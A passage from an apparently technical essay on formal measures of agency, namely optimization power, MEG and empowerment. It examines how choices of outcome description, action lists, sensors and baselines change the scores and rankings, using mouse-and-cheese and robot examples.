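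This reply works for optimization power when we state the outcomes, the ordering and the baseline. Renaming the outcomes doesn't change the score, and we can calculate the effect of counting them differently. For example, doubling the number of equally likely outcomes by adding worse ones always adds 1 bit. The reply also works for MEG if we state the target and the list of actions, and for empowerment if we state the actions, the sensors and the number of steps. It doesn't yet work for the verdict that something is an agent, because nobody has given a general rule for converting a verdict from one of the frames that Abel and colleagues describe to another.

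### Better and worse descriptions

The suggestion to choose frames by how well they predict works best for MEG and the device-or-agent test, since both already score predictions. If a mouse always takes the large piece of cheese, we can predict its choices from a target that specifies size, but not from one that specifies only "cheese". But we have to compare predictions of the same events, because it's easier to predict whether the mouse goes left or right than to also predict whether it walks, runs or creeps.

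We can also choose a baseline for optimization power by testing its predictions, if we can observe what happens without the system. Splitting the worst of eight states into nine and recounting changes the predicted chance that the machine breaks down from 1 in 8 to 9 in 16. A few dozen trials without the optimizer would normally show which prediction is closer. But such trials can't determine how to count all possible arrangements of a car's atoms.

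Prediction isn't the right test for empowerment. Whether a robot has a camera is a fact about the robot. If an observer chooses the sensors instead, the reading easiest to predict from the robot's actions is one that records its own commands.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that interpretations based on the intentional stance may vary with the level of agency an observer assumes. It looks instead for laws that govern a system at a coarse-grained level, independently of the laws that govern its parts. This approach would avoid depending on the observer's choice only if the system itself determined the coarse-grained level.

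### Whether rankings survive

Describing outcomes differently can change systems' optimization power scores, but it can't reverse their ranking if each system reaches a single outcome and the preference ordering is fixed. Whatever the baseline, a better outcome scores at least as high as a worse one. Rankings based on averages or sums of scores can reverse, as the gambles and the gardens showed.

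Listing the actions differently can reverse a MEG ranking even for a single choice. Suppose again that the cheese is on the right, and compare a mouse that goes right half the time with one that goes right a quarter of the time. They score 0 and 0.19 bits if the only options are left and right, but 0.21 and 0 bits if there are three ways of going left. The order reverses because MEG is also positive for a mouse that avoids the cheese more often than a random one would. If we make scores negative for mice that do worse than random, the mouse that finds the cheese more often ranks higher with either list of actions. For a fixed utility function, this signed score always ranks policies by their expected utility, so relisting the actions can't reverse the order.

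How agents rank by empowerment depends on what their sensors measure. A robot in an open room has more empowerment than one stuck beside a lamp switch if both sense only their position, and less if both sense only the lamp.

When descriptions disagree like this, we can leave some pairs of systems unranked. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a partial order for biological agency instead of an all-or-none verdict. It distinguishes autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness, and requires researchers to state the scale at which they describe a system. If we treated the two robots similarly, neither would rank above the other until we stated what each can sense.
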